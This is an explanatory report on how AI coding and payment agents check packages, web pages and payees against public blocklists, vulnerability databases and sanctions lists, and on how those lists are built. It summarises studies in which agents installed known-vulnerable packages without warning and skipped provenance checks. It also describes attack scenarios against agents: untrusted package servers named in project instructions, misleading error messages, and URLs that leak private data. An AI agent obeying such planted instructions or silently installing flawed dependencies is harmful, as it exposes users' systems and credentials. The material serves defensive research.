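# Public blocklists and vulnerability databases that AI agents depend on for safety

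## What agent safeguards look up in public lists

Public blocklists and vulnerability databases list known or suspected dangers, such as flawed or malicious software, web addresses that serve scams, and people and companies under sanctions. Government agencies, non-profits and companies maintain them, mostly for human users and older software such as web browsers. AI agents now rely on some of the same lists. An agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as running commands, browsing or making payments, with little human review of each step. The software around the model, called the harness, runs those tool calls and determines which need approval. A safeguard is any check, inside or outside the model, that can stop or flag an action. Some safeguards look items up in a list.

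Suppose a small firm asks an agent to add invoicing to its website. The agent installs an open-source package that produces PDF files, opens a supplier's web page to find the price of a template, and pays the supplier in a digital currency. The package may have a known flaw or be malware under a plausible name. The web page may be a fraudulent copy. The payee may be someone American firms are barred from dealing with. The agent can't reliably detect these problems from the text it sees, so each step needs to be checked against a different kind of list.

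Agent safeguards check packages against vulnerability and malware databases. Copilot, the coding agent of the code-hosting company GitHub, compares every new dependency (an outside package that a program needs) with the GitHub Advisory Database and tries to fix any problems it finds before finishing its work, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025). GitHub now automatically imports malware reports into the database from a community list under the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), according to its *Dependabot alerts on malicious packages across more ecosystems* (2026). A list that supplies entries to another list is called an upstream source.

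Agent safeguards check a web page against a reputation feed, which is a frequently updated set of listings or scores for addresses, domains, servers or files thought to be harmful. The main example is Google Safe Browsing, and Web Risk is its paid counterpart for commercial products. According to Google Cloud, the lists come from automatic algorithms and user feedback.

Safeguards can check an agent's payments against sanctions lists. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes the best known, the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list. According to OFAC's *Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) Lists*, banks and other US persons must block the assets of anyone on the list and generally may not deal with them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), changes to the list follow official notices in the Federal Register, the US government's gazette. Coinbase, a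 cryptocurrency company that offers wallets for agents, screens every transfer against OFAC's lists and blocks prohibited ones before they reach the blockchain.

| Family | Main example | Maintainer | Who may submit entries | What the safeguard does on a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability and malware databases | GitHub Advisory Database | GitHub | Contributors to OpenSSF's community list, among others | Reports the problem to the agent, which tries to fix it |
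| Reputation feeds | Google Safe Browsing | Google | Users may send feedback; Google compiles the list | Warns the user or refuses to open the page |
| Sanctions lists | SDN list | OFAC | The US government only, by official notice | Blocks the payment |

### The parts of a lookup

A lookup is a single query to check whether an item is on a list. The *item* is whatever the agent is about to use, such as a software package, web page or payee. The *identifier* is the text or number that represents the item in the query, such as a package's name and version or a digital wallet's address. The safeguard compares the identifier with a *copy of the list*, stored on the maintainer's server or the user's machine, using a *matching rule* that determines what counts as a match. The result is the *answer*, which the harness uses to choose an *action*.

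To check an address with Safe Browsing, the safeguard first converts it to a standard form, so that trivial differences in spelling do not matter. It then combines up to five versions of the host with up to six versions of the path to make a set of expressions, as Google's *URLs and Hashing* describes. For example, an invoice page in a folder called "pay", on the "shop" subdomain of a supplier's site, has two hosts (the subdomain and the main domain) and three paths (the page, its folder and the root of the site), which make six expressions. An entry for the main domain's root therefore covers every page on the site, while an entry for the full address covers only that page.

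Each expression then goes through SHA-256, a function that turns any text into a 32-byte number called a hash. To save bandwidth, the copy of the list on the user's machine holds only the beginning of each hash, usually the first four bytes. Four bytes allow about 4.3 billion values, so a safe address will sometimes share a beginning with a dangerous one. If the list held a million entries, a safe address with the maximum of thirty expressions would match one of them about 0.7% of the time (30 × 1,000,000 ÷ 2³²). That is far too often to block every match, so a local match only triggers a second query to the server to confirm whether the address is listed, as Google Cloud's *Using the Update API* explains for Web Risk.

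Packages take less work to identify but need a more detailed matching rule, because a flaw usually affects only some versions. A lookup can also return more than a yes or no. GitHub (2026) offers coding agents a tool that sends the project's dependencies to the Advisory Database and returns the affected packages, the severity and a fixed version. The tool makes this query only when the user asks the agent to check. Payees are even harder to match, because two people can share a name.

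Copies of a list also become outdated. Google's *Terms of Service* for Safe Browsing allow a developer to treat an address as unsafe only if the information is less than thirty minutes old. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, checks a site's hostname before it fetches a page and keeps the answer for five minutes, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. It sends only the hostname, so the same answer applies to every page on that host. The query goes to a blocklist that Anthropic maintains, so some agent safeguards that look like lookups in a public list actually use a company's own list.

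A lookup can lead to a repair instead of a refusal. GitHub users can assign an alert from its database to an agent, which then rewrites the code. If a package contains malware and no repaired version exists, the agent can go back to the last version known to be safe. GitHub's *Dependabot alerts are now assignable to AI agents for remediation* (2026) tells users to review the result every time, because agents produce incomplete patches and introduce new problems. A wrong entry in the database can also lead an agent to damage a program.

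### Missed threats, false matches and missing answers

A missed threat is a harmful item that passes because no entry matches it, such as a malicious package that an attacker registered this morning and nobody has yet reported. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of AI-written software, states that the usual controls on dependencies protect against known risks and may not flag a new package on a recognised registry.

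A false match is a harmless item that the safeguard flags. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, built a check that runs before an agent installs a Python package and, among other things, looks for names suspiciously close to those of popular packages. It wrongly flagged five of the 1,000 most downloaded Python packages because its matching rule was too loose. For example, tomli and toml are both real packages, but their names differ by one letter. A false entry, which lists something harmless as dangerous, has the same effect even if the matching rule is perfect. A looser rule catches more disguised threats but also flags more harmless items, and no setting eliminates both missed threats and false matches. Google asks developers in *Permitted Use* to tell their users that Safe Browsing can make both errors.

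A lookup can fail because the server is down or the network blocks it. A safeguard fails open if it then allows the action, and fails closed if it blocks the action. For example, a package check fails open if it times out and lets the installation proceed. Claude Code's web tool fails closed. If the user's network blocks Anthropic's server, every fetch fails until the user allows the connection or turns off the check with a setting that Anthropic documents. With the check off, the tool will try any address without consulting the blocklist.

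When a list is unavailable, a safeguard that fails closed stops work for everyone who depends on the list, including the great majority whose next action was harmless. A safeguard that fails open lets work continue, but an attacker can then bypass it by taking the list offline or cutting one machine off from it. Failing closed seems clearly right for a payment, but much less so for opening a recipe. It also tempts annoyed users to turn the check off entirely, which leaves them less protected than if the safeguard had failed open for an hour.

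### What absence from a list means

A blocklist contains only things that somebody has found to be bad, so an item that isn't on it may still be unsafe.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100 of every 100,000 packages are malicious and that the list includes 60 of them when the agent queries it. The other 40 are among the 99,940 packages that pass, so a passing package has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of being malicious, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the lookup. This is a real but modest improvement. For packages published within the last hour, the list may include almost none of the malicious ones, in which case passing the lookup is almost no evidence that a package is safe.

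The gap in sanctions lists is partly deliberate. Under OFAC's "50 Percent Rule", a company is blocked if blocked persons together own half of it or more, directly or indirectly. For example, a company is blocked if two people on the SDN list each own a quarter of its shares. The company itself need not be on the list, so a search for its name may return no match.

Unlike a blocklist, an allowlist holds items that someone has approved, and anything absent from it is blocked or needs permission. This guards against brand-new threats but also holds up every harmless new item. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why the company found a list of trusted sites inadequate for its own agents. Many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so an attacker can route an agent through a trusted domain to a hostile one. Strict lists also raise so many false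 alarms that people learn to click through the warnings.

OpenAI's alternative is a kind of allowlist that contains exact addresses rather than sites. The agent may load an address automatically if an independent web crawler has already seen that exact address in public. An unknown address leads to a warning or a search for another source. The check is meant to stop one kind of attack, in which an attacker tricks an agent into requesting an address with the user's private data written into it. An address that was already public is unlikely to contain such data. OpenAI adds that a match does not make the page's content trustworthy. An item's presence on an allowlist shows only that it met the list's test, which may be unrelated to the danger at hand.

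### When the reader is an agent

All of this was already true when people read the lists. Many of the practices around the lists assume that a person will read the result. Google requires developers who show a Safe Browsing warning to use words such as "suspected" or "possible", and to offer the user more information about the threat. OFAC publishes steps a person can follow to check whether a possible match on a live wire transfer is valid. Whether agents change the situation, and by how much, depends on a few claims that evidence can support or undercut.

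Bagmar and Saraf argue that developers used to get away with installing packages carelessly because they glanced at the command before pressing enter and might notice an odd name. Agents remove that check, and none of the four harnesses in the study queried a vulnerability database in its place. But the study had no comparison group of human developers, so it is unknown how much developers caught this way. Some agents still ask the user to approve individual commands. Jha and colleagues distinguish these from agents whose user sees only the finished outcome, and note that one product can work either way. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's manual mode has the user approve certain actions before they run, while in auto mode a classifier, a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, reviews them instead.

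Coinbase's wallets let agents spend without human approval of each transaction, as The Paypers' *Coinbase launches agentic wallets for autonomous AI agents* reported. Enzer, Fletcher and colleagues (2026), in *So Your AI Agent Sent Stablecoin to an Iranian Wallet*, warn that this removes the points at which firms traditionally vetted the other party, while OFAC can still impose civil penalties whether or not a firm knew about or intended the violation. They propose that agents stop when they encounter certain red flags and pass them to a human reviewer.

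An agent that installs a package seconds after reading its name depends on what the list contains at that moment. An entry added an hour later comes too late to prevent the installation, though it would sometimes have protected a slower human. Speed also helps the defence, because a harness can check the list before every action, which no person would have the patience to do.

The last claim is that many agents share one list, so its errors reach all of them at once. GitHub has extended its dependency check from Copilot to agents from other companies, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and has it on by default, according to GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026). Users of all three therefore rely on the same entries in the Advisory Database for protection, and a missing entry exposes them all. Google has long offered Safe Browsing free to other developers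 and browser makers, so its gaps have also affected many people at once, but those people did not all react alike to a warning or to its absence. Copies of the same agent may well react alike. Bagmar and Saraf ran each of 72 pairings of attack and agent set-up ten times, and in 56 of them all ten runs ended the same way.

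## How a coding agent checks a package before installing it

A list of dangerous packages protects a project only if a safeguard checks it at the right moment. For example, a small firm's agent may need a package that produces PDF files. The agent gets the package from a registry, a public store of packages, using a package manager such as pip (for Python), npm (for JavaScript) or Cargo (for Rust). A safeguard could look up the package at several points in this process, but later checks can prevent less harm.

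| Step | What happens | What a lookup at this point can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring | The agent writes the package's name and version into the manifest, the file that lists the project's dependencies | All harm, because the package never enters the project |
| Installing | The agent runs a command; the package manager downloads the package and its dependencies, and may run code from them | All harm, if the lookup comes before the command |
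| Testing | The agent loads the package to see whether it works, which runs more of its code | Harm from using the package, but not from code that ran during the install |
| Submitting | The agent opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that people can review before it joins the shared code | Harm to the shared code, but not to the machine the agent worked on |
| Running | The firm's website goes live with the package inside | Further harm, once somebody replaces the package |

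Installing a package can run code as well as copy files. For example, a package may include a script that compiles part of it for the user's machine, and the package manager runs that script with the permissions of whoever gave the command. On a developer's computer, the script can often read passwords and access keys. According to GitHub, which owns npm, attackers use install scripts to steal credentials instead of waiting for a program to use the package. Looking up a malicious package even one second after installing it may therefore be too late to prevent harm.

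An accidental flaw in a package does no harm until the program is running and somebody exploits it, so looking the package up when the code is submitted works nearly as well as doing so earlier, as long as someone acts on the result.

npm recently made late lookups more useful. Version 12, whose release The Hacker News (2026) reported in July, no longer runs install scripts from dependencies by default. Developers approve the packages they trust, and npm saves the approvals in the project's manifest, according to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026). A lookup straight after an npm install can therefore now come before any of the package's code has run. But agents often load a new package at once to test it, and an agent that may run any command could approve the scripts itself. The change also does nothing for pip or Cargo.

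### How often agents choose vulnerable versions

In pull requests, agents pick package versions with known flaws somewhat more often than people do. In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026), Singla, Çakar and colleagues examined 117,062 dependency changes in 2,807 popular GitHub repositories. For each package that a pull request added or updated, they searched a public vulnerability database for flaws disclosed before the pull request. Agents chose a vulnerable version in 924 of 37,574 cases (2.46%), and people did in 659 of 40,110 (1.64%).

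A safe version already existed in 87% of the agents' cases, so a lookup could usually have found one. The agents' choices were also harder to repair. About 37% needed a new major version, which can break existing code, compared with 13% of people's choices. Overall, 826 of the agents' changes fixed a vulnerability and 924 introduced one, while 1,975 of people's changes fixed one and 659 introduced one.

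The comparison with people is weak evidence that agents are worse at the same job. Singla and colleagues do not know whether the two groups worked on similar tasks, and offer the human figures only as context. Their totals suggest the tasks differed, since human pull requests averaged nearly ten dependency changes and agents' pull requests fewer than two. The vulnerabilities in the dependencies people chose were also more often critical.

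New packages may be rare in agents' work. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that only 1.3% of agents' pull requests added a new library, and that 75% of the new libraries had a version constraint. However, the specified version can still be vulnerable. Pull requests also don't show packages that an agent installed while working and then removed, and a malicious package could have done its damage by then.

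### GitHub's check before the pull request

GitHub automatically checks new dependencies against its Advisory Database when a coding agent submits its work. The check has covered Copilot's agent since October 2025 and other companies' agents since June 2026. It doesn't require a paid security licence, and an owner can turn it off in the repository's Copilot settings.

GitHub's documentation page *Risks and mitigations* states that the check looks for malware advisories and for vulnerabilities rated High or Critical under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), meaning those that score at least 7 on a scale of 0 to 10. This threshold stops agents from rewriting code over minor flaws, but it may let most flaws through. In the data that Singla and colleagues collected, 62% of the vulnerabilities that agents introduced were Moderate or Low. Under the documentation's wording, a flaw that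 nobody has scored yet would also pass.

By the time the pull request is ready, the agent has probably already installed and run the package, but GitHub limits the damage that malware could do. According to GitHub's *Application card* for its Copilot agents, the cloud agent works in a temporary environment behind a firewall and can use only the passwords and keys that someone has added there. Malware that ran in that environment would find less to steal and have trouble sending it out.

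Copilot's command-line tool runs on the developer's own machine, where an attacker could steal more. The safeguards listed in the card are mainly limits on file access and requests for the user's permission, and they don't include a dependency lookup. Users can turn off the permission requests, and the card notes that people who let the tool work autonomously typically do. Developers who build on Copilot's software kit can add their own check before each tool call.

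The tool that queries the database on request, which GitHub released as a preview in May 2026, can run earlier, before the agent saves its changes to the project's history. It works only in repositories where users have turned on alerts from Dependabot, GitHub's service for finding and updating vulnerable dependencies. Users can assign those alerts to an agent, but the alerts cover dependencies that a project already has, so the package may have been in use for months.

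### What agents do without a lookup

Many agents never reach GitHub's check, or install packages well before they do. In June 2026, Bagmar and Saraf tested what happens in these cases with nine pairings of harness and model: Claude Code with three Claude models, Copilot's command-line tool with two of those models, OpenAI's Codex with three OpenAI models, and the code editor Cursor with its automatic choice of model. Without mentioning security, they asked each agent to install a small project's dependencies and make sure the project worked.

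One set of tests used ten popular Python packages, including requests, Jinja2 and cryptography. In each test, the project's dependency file pinned one package to an exact version with a published flaw. All ten versions installed and loaded cleanly, so compatibility problems could not push an agent towards a safer one. Each of the nine pairings attempted each package three times, and the agents installed the vulnerable version in all 270 runs.

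Only Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned the flaw, and only after installing the package. It did so in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code and 15 of 30 in Copilot's tool. The other seven pairings of model and tool installed the package in all 210 runs without mentioning the flaw, although the models could describe these flaws when asked about them directly.

Bagmar and Saraf count a warning that comes after installation as a failure. That is right for a malicious package but seems harsh here because, as they acknowledge, the developer can still change the version before anyone uses the program. An agent that installs the version a project requires is also following instructions. But no agent raised the problem before running the command, though it could have.

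Another experiment tested whether agents pass on the warnings they receive. Bagmar and Saraf told Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to create a new project and install one of 20 vulnerable package versions, and repeated this for Python, Rust and JavaScript. pip and Cargo printed no warning about known flaws, and neither model mentioned any. npm automatically checks for known flaws at the end of an install and prints what it finds. Opus relayed npm's warning to the user in all 20 runs, while GPT-5.5 relayed it in only one.

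Opus gave no warning in any of the 20 pip runs here, although it gave 28 warnings in 30 runs in the earlier test. Bagmar and Saraf attribute this partly to the task's framing as a direct order to install something. The flaws also came from a 2026 set of advisories, so the model may not have learned about all of them in training. Either explanation is a reason not to rely on a model's memory in place of a lookup.

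Prompts helped when they named the right problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused a vulnerable version of the package urllib3 in two of ten runs without special instructions, and in all ten when told to check every pinned version against known flaws. This result covers only one model and one package. Prompts about suspicious package sources did not have the same effect. With the most specific of these prompts, OpenAI's models noticed a hidden, untrusted source in 93% of runs, up from none, but still installed a vulnerable version every time. An agent also has to consult a list to catch flaws published after its model's training ended, because a prompt can't make the model recall them.

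### A lookup before the command runs

The choice of harness, the software around the model, changed the results as much as the choice of model. In one attack, a project's instructions sent the agent to an untrusted package server on the local machine. Opus 4.8 caught this in all ten runs in Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 in Copilot's tool. When the server was on the public internet, Sonnet 4.6 caught the attack in none of ten runs in Claude Code and all ten in Copilot's tool, so neither harness was consistently safer. Jha and colleagues found in their survey that most defences for AI-written software rely on the model's judgement, which varied a great deal between harnesses in these tests.

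Bagmar and Saraf therefore argue for a fixed check in the harness. Their check is a Claude Code hook, a small program that the harness runs at a set point. When the agent issues a pip install command, the harness passes it to the hook before running it. The hook identifies the packages, versions and sources the command would use, and reads any dependency file it refers to. It then runs seven checks, most of them for suspicious names and sources. The last sends each pinned version to OSV (Open Source Vulnerabilities), a public database that matches flaws to package versions. If any check finds a problem, the hook blocks the command and returns the reason, so that the agent can correct itself or ask the user. For a vulnerable version, the hook also gives the lowest fixed version.

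The hook stopped 10 of the 11 attack scenarios, including the vulnerable versions that every agent had installed. It missed an attack in which an error message recommended a real but unrelated package, because nothing about the package itself looked wrong. Every agent had refused that package without the hook's help, because the advice came from a suspicious source.

Bagmar and Saraf report a false-match rate of 0.5% on popular packages for the hook's checks on names and sources, but give no such rate for the OSV lookup. To reduce needless blocks, the hook flags a version only if a fixed one exists. That is sensible for old flaws, because the agent can install the fixed version, but a listed flaw with no fix passes without a warning. Records of malicious packages often have no fixed version either, so the same rule would probably discard them. The hook doesn't query OSV if neither the command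 nor the file pins a version.

Bagmar and Saraf describe the hook as a demonstration and list several limits. It understands only pip install commands, so other ways of installing Python packages can bypass it. They tested it on the scenarios they had designed it to catch, and did not test it against attackers who adapt to it. They also had only one example of most attack types.

They suggest that a production version should examine everything the package manager is about to install, instead of the text of the command. This would be a large improvement, because most installed packages are dependencies of other packages and never appear in a command. Bagmar and Saraf cite an earlier estimate that installing an average npm package means trusting 79 others.

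### Tests on newer models

*YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) tested two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in a harness called OpenCode. Each agent attempted 60 programming tasks three times. The tasks required an outside package but didn't name one. In the runs where the agent declared the expected package, Opus chose an outdated version 29% of the time and DeepSeek 39%. An outdated version isn't necessarily vulnerable, but it lacks every security fix released since.

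The agents chose outdated versions mainly because they relied on memory. When they used a package manager's command that fetches the latest release, neither agent declared an outdated version of a Python or JavaScript package. GitHub Actions, a system of reusable steps for building and testing software, has no such command, and both agents wrote an outdated version from memory in all 30 runs. Recalling old versions would also explain why so many of the vulnerable choices that Singla and colleagues found needed a major upgrade.

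Sharma and colleagues built a tool that checks packages before the agent saves the manifest. It looks up each package's latest release in the registry and blocks the change if the agent has chosen an older version or a package that doesn't exist. With the tool, the agents ended on the latest release in 39 of 42 outdated Opus runs (93%) and 52 of 54 outdated DeepSeek runs (96%). The tool doesn't query a vulnerability list, but a safeguard could do so at the same point. This would also cover GitHub Actions, which have no install command for a hook to intercept.

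Two of the failures happened because DeepSeek distrusted the tool, which had recommended releases newer than the model's training data. DeepSeek flagged the tool's message as a possible attempt by an attacker to manipulate it in 9 of 30 GitHub Actions runs, while Opus never did. Claude Code tells the model that such messages come from a hook and should be treated as coming from the user, whereas OpenCode passed on the same text without explaining its origin. Agents are usually right to be suspicious of unexplained instructions, so the harness needs to make clear where a lookup's answer came from.

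Querying the wrong source can also mislead an agent. In two runs, DeepSeek looked up the latest releases in a search service with an outdated index and got old versions.

Always installing the newest release is also risky, because a malicious release is the newest one on the day it appears, when the lists are least likely to include it. In July 2026 GitHub introduced a default waiting period for Dependabot's routine version updates, because attackers hope to spread a bad release before anyone notices. Sharma and colleagues object that such delays leave projects on outdated versions for longer. An agent could balance these risks by looking up the installed version in a vulnerability database, then updating at once if it has a listed flaw and otherwise waiting a few days.

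*Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (Shan, 2026) tested whether agents verify where software comes from. Some projects publish evidence of this, such as digital signatures or records of how they built the software. In the main experiment, agents opened any of this evidence before installing in only nine of 1,920 trials, all with Claude Sonnet 5. They never ran a command to verify it, either in that experiment or in 194 further trials with other models. Claude Fable 5, the most capable and expensive model in the study, didn't open any evidence in 50 trials. Making the agent request approval for each command did not help, but a script granted every request, so the study doesn't show how often a person would have stopped an install.

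Shan ran the trials without network access, so the agents could not have queried an online vulnerability list. Neither study repeated the test with known-vulnerable versions, and newer models may do better on it. But Shan concludes that the check should be built into the harness, because neither a more expensive model nor an approval step provided one.

In Bagmar and Saraf's 270 runs, the agents installed the vulnerable packages because none of the harnesses queried OSV. The ten flaws have identifiers dating from 2020 to 2024, and the hook's OSV lookup caught the vulnerable-version scenario, so a faster or more complete database would not have changed any of the results.

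## How a software flaw becomes a database record

A lookup can flag a vulnerable package only if someone has recorded which versions have the flaw. Several organisations contribute to that record, and each checks only part of it.

Suppose a researcher discovers that the small firm's PDF package runs commands hidden in image files, so anyone who can upload a logo can take over the firm's web server. Once the researcher reports the flaw, it goes through some or all of the following steps, not always in this order.

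| Step | Who does it | What they check | What they may not check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning an identifier and publishing a record | A numbering authority, often the vendor, or MITRE | Whether the report describes a vulnerability, and whether it is one flaw or several | Whether anyone can reproduce the flaw |
| Adding data to the record | CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Signs of exploitation and the likely damage | Which products have the flaw |
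| Enriching the record | NIST, the US standards agency | The type of weakness, the affected products and sometimes the severity | Flaws outside three priority groups |
| Linking the flaw to packages | GitHub's reviewers and some programming-language communities | The package's name, the affected versions and the fixed version | Software that doesn't come from a package registry |
| Listing the flaw as exploited | CISA | Evidence that attackers have used it | Flaws that nobody has seen attackers use |

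### The identifier and the record

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly known flaw an identifier, such as CVE-2024-26289, so that people know they are discussing the same flaw. MITRE, a US non-profit, runs the programme under a government-funded contract that nearly expired in 2025.

The researcher first asks a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) for an identifier. CNAs are organisations, many of them software vendors, that the CVE programme authorises to assign identifiers. If no CNA covers the product, the researcher can submit a public form to MITRE. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, the CNA decides whether the flaw belongs on the list and whether it needs more than one identifier. The record must include a description with the type of flaw, the vendor and the affected code. The expected impact and the state of any fix are optional.

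The CNA can reserve an identifier while it works out the details, or reject the report. If the vendor later challenges the flaw, the record may carry a "disputed" tag. But none of the steps NIST describes requires anyone to reproduce the flaw. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* that AI had invented 54 of 55 flaws from one GitHub repository, and that these fake flaws still reached the US government's database.

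An identifier alone is of little use to a machine. CVE-2024-26289, for example, is a flaw in PMB, a program for managing libraries. The record, as republished by the European vulnerability site GCVE (2024), names the vendor and the product and gives three ranges of affected versions:

| First affected version | First version without the flaw |
|---|---|
| 7.3.1 | 7.3.18 |
| 7.4.1 | 7.4.9 |
| 7.5.1 | 7.5.6-2 |

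A safeguard that finds PMB 7.4.5 on a server can use the record's version ranges to identify that version as flawed and 7.4.9 as the fix. Without the ranges, it could only ignore the flaw or flag every version of PMB, including the repaired ones, and without the product's name it couldn't match the record to any software. The safeguard would pass version 7.2 because it is outside all three ranges, although the record doesn't show whether anyone tested that version.

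The information CNAs supply varies in quality. In a 2025 record for IBM's Voice Gateway, republished by GCVE (2025), IBM put nine version numbers into one field, separated by commas and, in one place, a full stop. A person can read this easily, but a program that expects one version per field would find no match for version 1.0.5. The same record also lists standardised product names with one version each, which solves the problem.

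CISA then adds its own assessment to many records. For a 2024 flaw in an update server from the security company Bitdefender, CISA recorded that it knew of no exploitation, that attackers could not easily automate an attack, and that a successful attack would give them total control. CISA added this about seven hours after publication, according to the timestamps in GCVE (2024). Such assessments help people decide what to fix first, but a safeguard still needs data on which products and versions the flaw affects.

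### Product names and package names

Vulnerability databases identify software in two main ways. The older one is Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), a standard for naming products. If one company's inventory lists "Google Chrome" and another's lists "Chrome Browser", a tool can convert both to the same CPE name, as BaseFortify, which sells such software, explains in *Make Sense of It All* (2026).

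The CPE name for Log4j, a widely used Java logging library, is `cpe:2.3:a:apache:log4j:*:*:*:*:*:*:*:*`. The "2.3" is the version of the naming standard, and the "a" stands for application. The vendor, product and version follow, then further details such as the language. An asterisk stands for any value, so in a vulnerability record this name would cover every version of Log4j, as the alert service OpenCVE notes. A CPE name identifies a product, whether or not it is vulnerable. To record what is vulnerable, analysts combine names with version ranges, and sometimes with conditions such as the operating system, in an *applicability statement*.

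A coding agent, however, installs packages, and one product can consist of several. Log4j's developers publish log4j-core and log4j-api separately, and the Log4Shell flaw of 2021 was only in log4j-core. A safeguard that checks only the CPE name could therefore wrongly flag a project that uses log4j-api alone. Another safeguard might search the CPE names for "log4j-core" and find nothing. BaseFortify acknowledges that packages such as log4j-core, urllib3 and lodash don't always fit well into a CPE-based inventory.

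The GitHub Advisory Database and OSV instead identify a package by its registry and its name there. Names are unique within a registry, so there is no need to guess which product an entry refers to. Each entry gives the version that introduced the flaw and the version that fixed it, if there is one.

People still have to write these entries. A package's developers can publish an advisory on GitHub and ask GitHub, which is a CNA, for a CVE identifier. GitHub also imports new CVE records automatically, but marks them "unreviewed" until its staff have checked them and linked them to packages. Dependabot doesn't send alerts for unreviewed entries. OSV copies GitHub's reviewed entries and adds those from other databases, such as those the Python and Rust communities maintain. A flaw can therefore appear in OSV before NIST has analysed it, or without ever getting a CVE identifier.

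Some services combine the two kinds of database for agents. *A free CVE feed for agents* (cve.now, 2026) describes a feed that merges the CVE list, OSV, GitHub's advisories and NIST's data, and labels model-written summaries. This saves an agent several queries, but the feed can't include flaws that are missing from all its sources.

### Flaws that attackers are using

CISA also keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. A flaw must have a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy to be listed. US federal agencies must fix listed flaws by a deadline, which used to be about two weeks and can now be much shorter. *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) reported that CISA added four flaws on 20 November and gave agencies until 23 November to fix them.

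All four were in business software that runs on servers, such as VMware vCenter and SAP NetWeaver. Cisco's security research group, Talos, counted 54 KEV entries in 2025 for firewalls, virtual private networks and other network equipment. The catalog is a good guide to what an organisation should repair first but will rarely help an agent choose a package. Attackers may also exploit a flaw for some time before CISA can confirm that they are doing so.

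### Why the NVD fell behind

NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) copies new CVE records within about an hour of publication. Analysts then enrich them by adding the details that tools and security teams need. An analyst reads the references in the record, searches the web for more, and assigns a category of weakness. The analyst adds a severity score if nobody else has, and writes the applicability statement. A second person checks the result before publication. Analysts use only public information, so they can't see a vendor's private tests.

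NIST's analysts, who work for a contractor, generally kept up until their contract lapsed in February 2024. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) attributes this largely to poor planning. NIST had known since July 2022 that its contractor could not compete for the renewal, but it had no new contract until May 2024 and no fully trained team until November. It had also lost about half of the database's funding when CISA did not renew its yearly contribution of nearly $3.8 million.

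NIST promised to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. That required processing about 6,200 records a month, but through the end of 2025 it never processed more than 5,000 in a month. The inspector general estimated that even a fully trained team working only on enrichment would have processed about 5,300. The backlog grew from about 13,000 records in June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025. NIST had no strategic plan for the database, and after missing its deadline it did not announce a new one.

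NIST was sometimes slow to enrich even the most urgent flaws. The inspector general examined 226 flaws that NIST had not yet analysed when they entered the KEV catalog between February 2024 and December 2025. NIST took longer than one weekday to enrich 34% of them. The evaluators chose that standard themselves, as NIST had no such deadline at the time. NIST's description of its process now includes a one-day target for these flaws.

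NIST and CISA also duplicated some of the work. CISA began its own enrichment programme in May 2024, using the same contractor. NIST did not start using CISA's data until March 2025, because NIST's system could not show which agency had supplied an entry. The inspector general found at least 21,000 cases in which both agencies had done the same task, which cost NIST about $200,000. CISA stopped writing applicability statements in December 2024, partly because they took so long. NIST is now the only federal source of these statements. Vendors who want a new product name in the CPE dictionary have had to ask by email.

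The inspector general also questioned whether NIST should score severity when someone else already has. Three of the office's specialists scored a sample of flaws, with two scoring each flaw independently. The two agreed on only 8 of 69 flaws (12%), and an AI model was about as inconsistent. The test was strict, because any difference in a component of the score counted as disagreement, even if both specialists would have rated the flaw "High". NIST objected that its own analysts train for months and check one another's scores. Still, the result is a reason for caution about GitHub's check on coding agents, which looks only for flaws rated High or Critical, because two competent people may disagree about whether a flaw meets that threshold.

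NIST accepted all six recommendations but disputed the evaluation's fairness. Its lawyers argued that the law requires NIST to rate the severity of flaws in open-source software, and that comparing its work with CISA's was misleading because CISA has no such duty. The inspector general replied that no law requires NIST to use this scoring system or to calculate a score for every flaw. Both agreed that NIST's existing process could not keep pace.

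### The change of April 2026

On 15 April 2026 NIST gave up trying to enrich every record. NIST (2026) reported that submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025. It had enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and had still fallen further behind. It now gives priority to three groups:

- flaws in the KEV catalog
- flaws in software that the federal government uses
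- flaws in "critical software", as a 2021 executive order defines it

The third group includes software that runs with special privileges, has direct access to networks or computing resources, or controls access to data. It also includes software that depends directly on such components. This definition could cover many packages or few, depending on how NIST reads it. If the small firm's PDF package is obscure, a flaw in it could well fall outside all three groups.

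Other flaws still appear in the database, but with the status "Not Scheduled". NIST gave the same status to its whole backlog of records from before March 2026, none of which were in the KEV catalog. It also stopped routinely scoring flaws that already had a score, and now reanalyses a changed record only if it knows that the change affects its own data. Users can email NIST to ask it to enrich a particular record, which it will do "as resources allow". NIST acknowledges that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws.

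Just Security's *NIST Can't Keep Up. The Whole Digital Ecosystem Will Soon Feel It* (2026) criticises the new policy as the product of scarcity. Large companies can buy commercial data to fill the gaps, but a rural hospital or school district often can't. Prioritising exploited flaws also means that some victims have been attacked before the analysis begins. Just Security wants Congress to restore full enrichment, with tens of millions of dollars more a year and several times as many analysts as the 21 in place when the policy changed.

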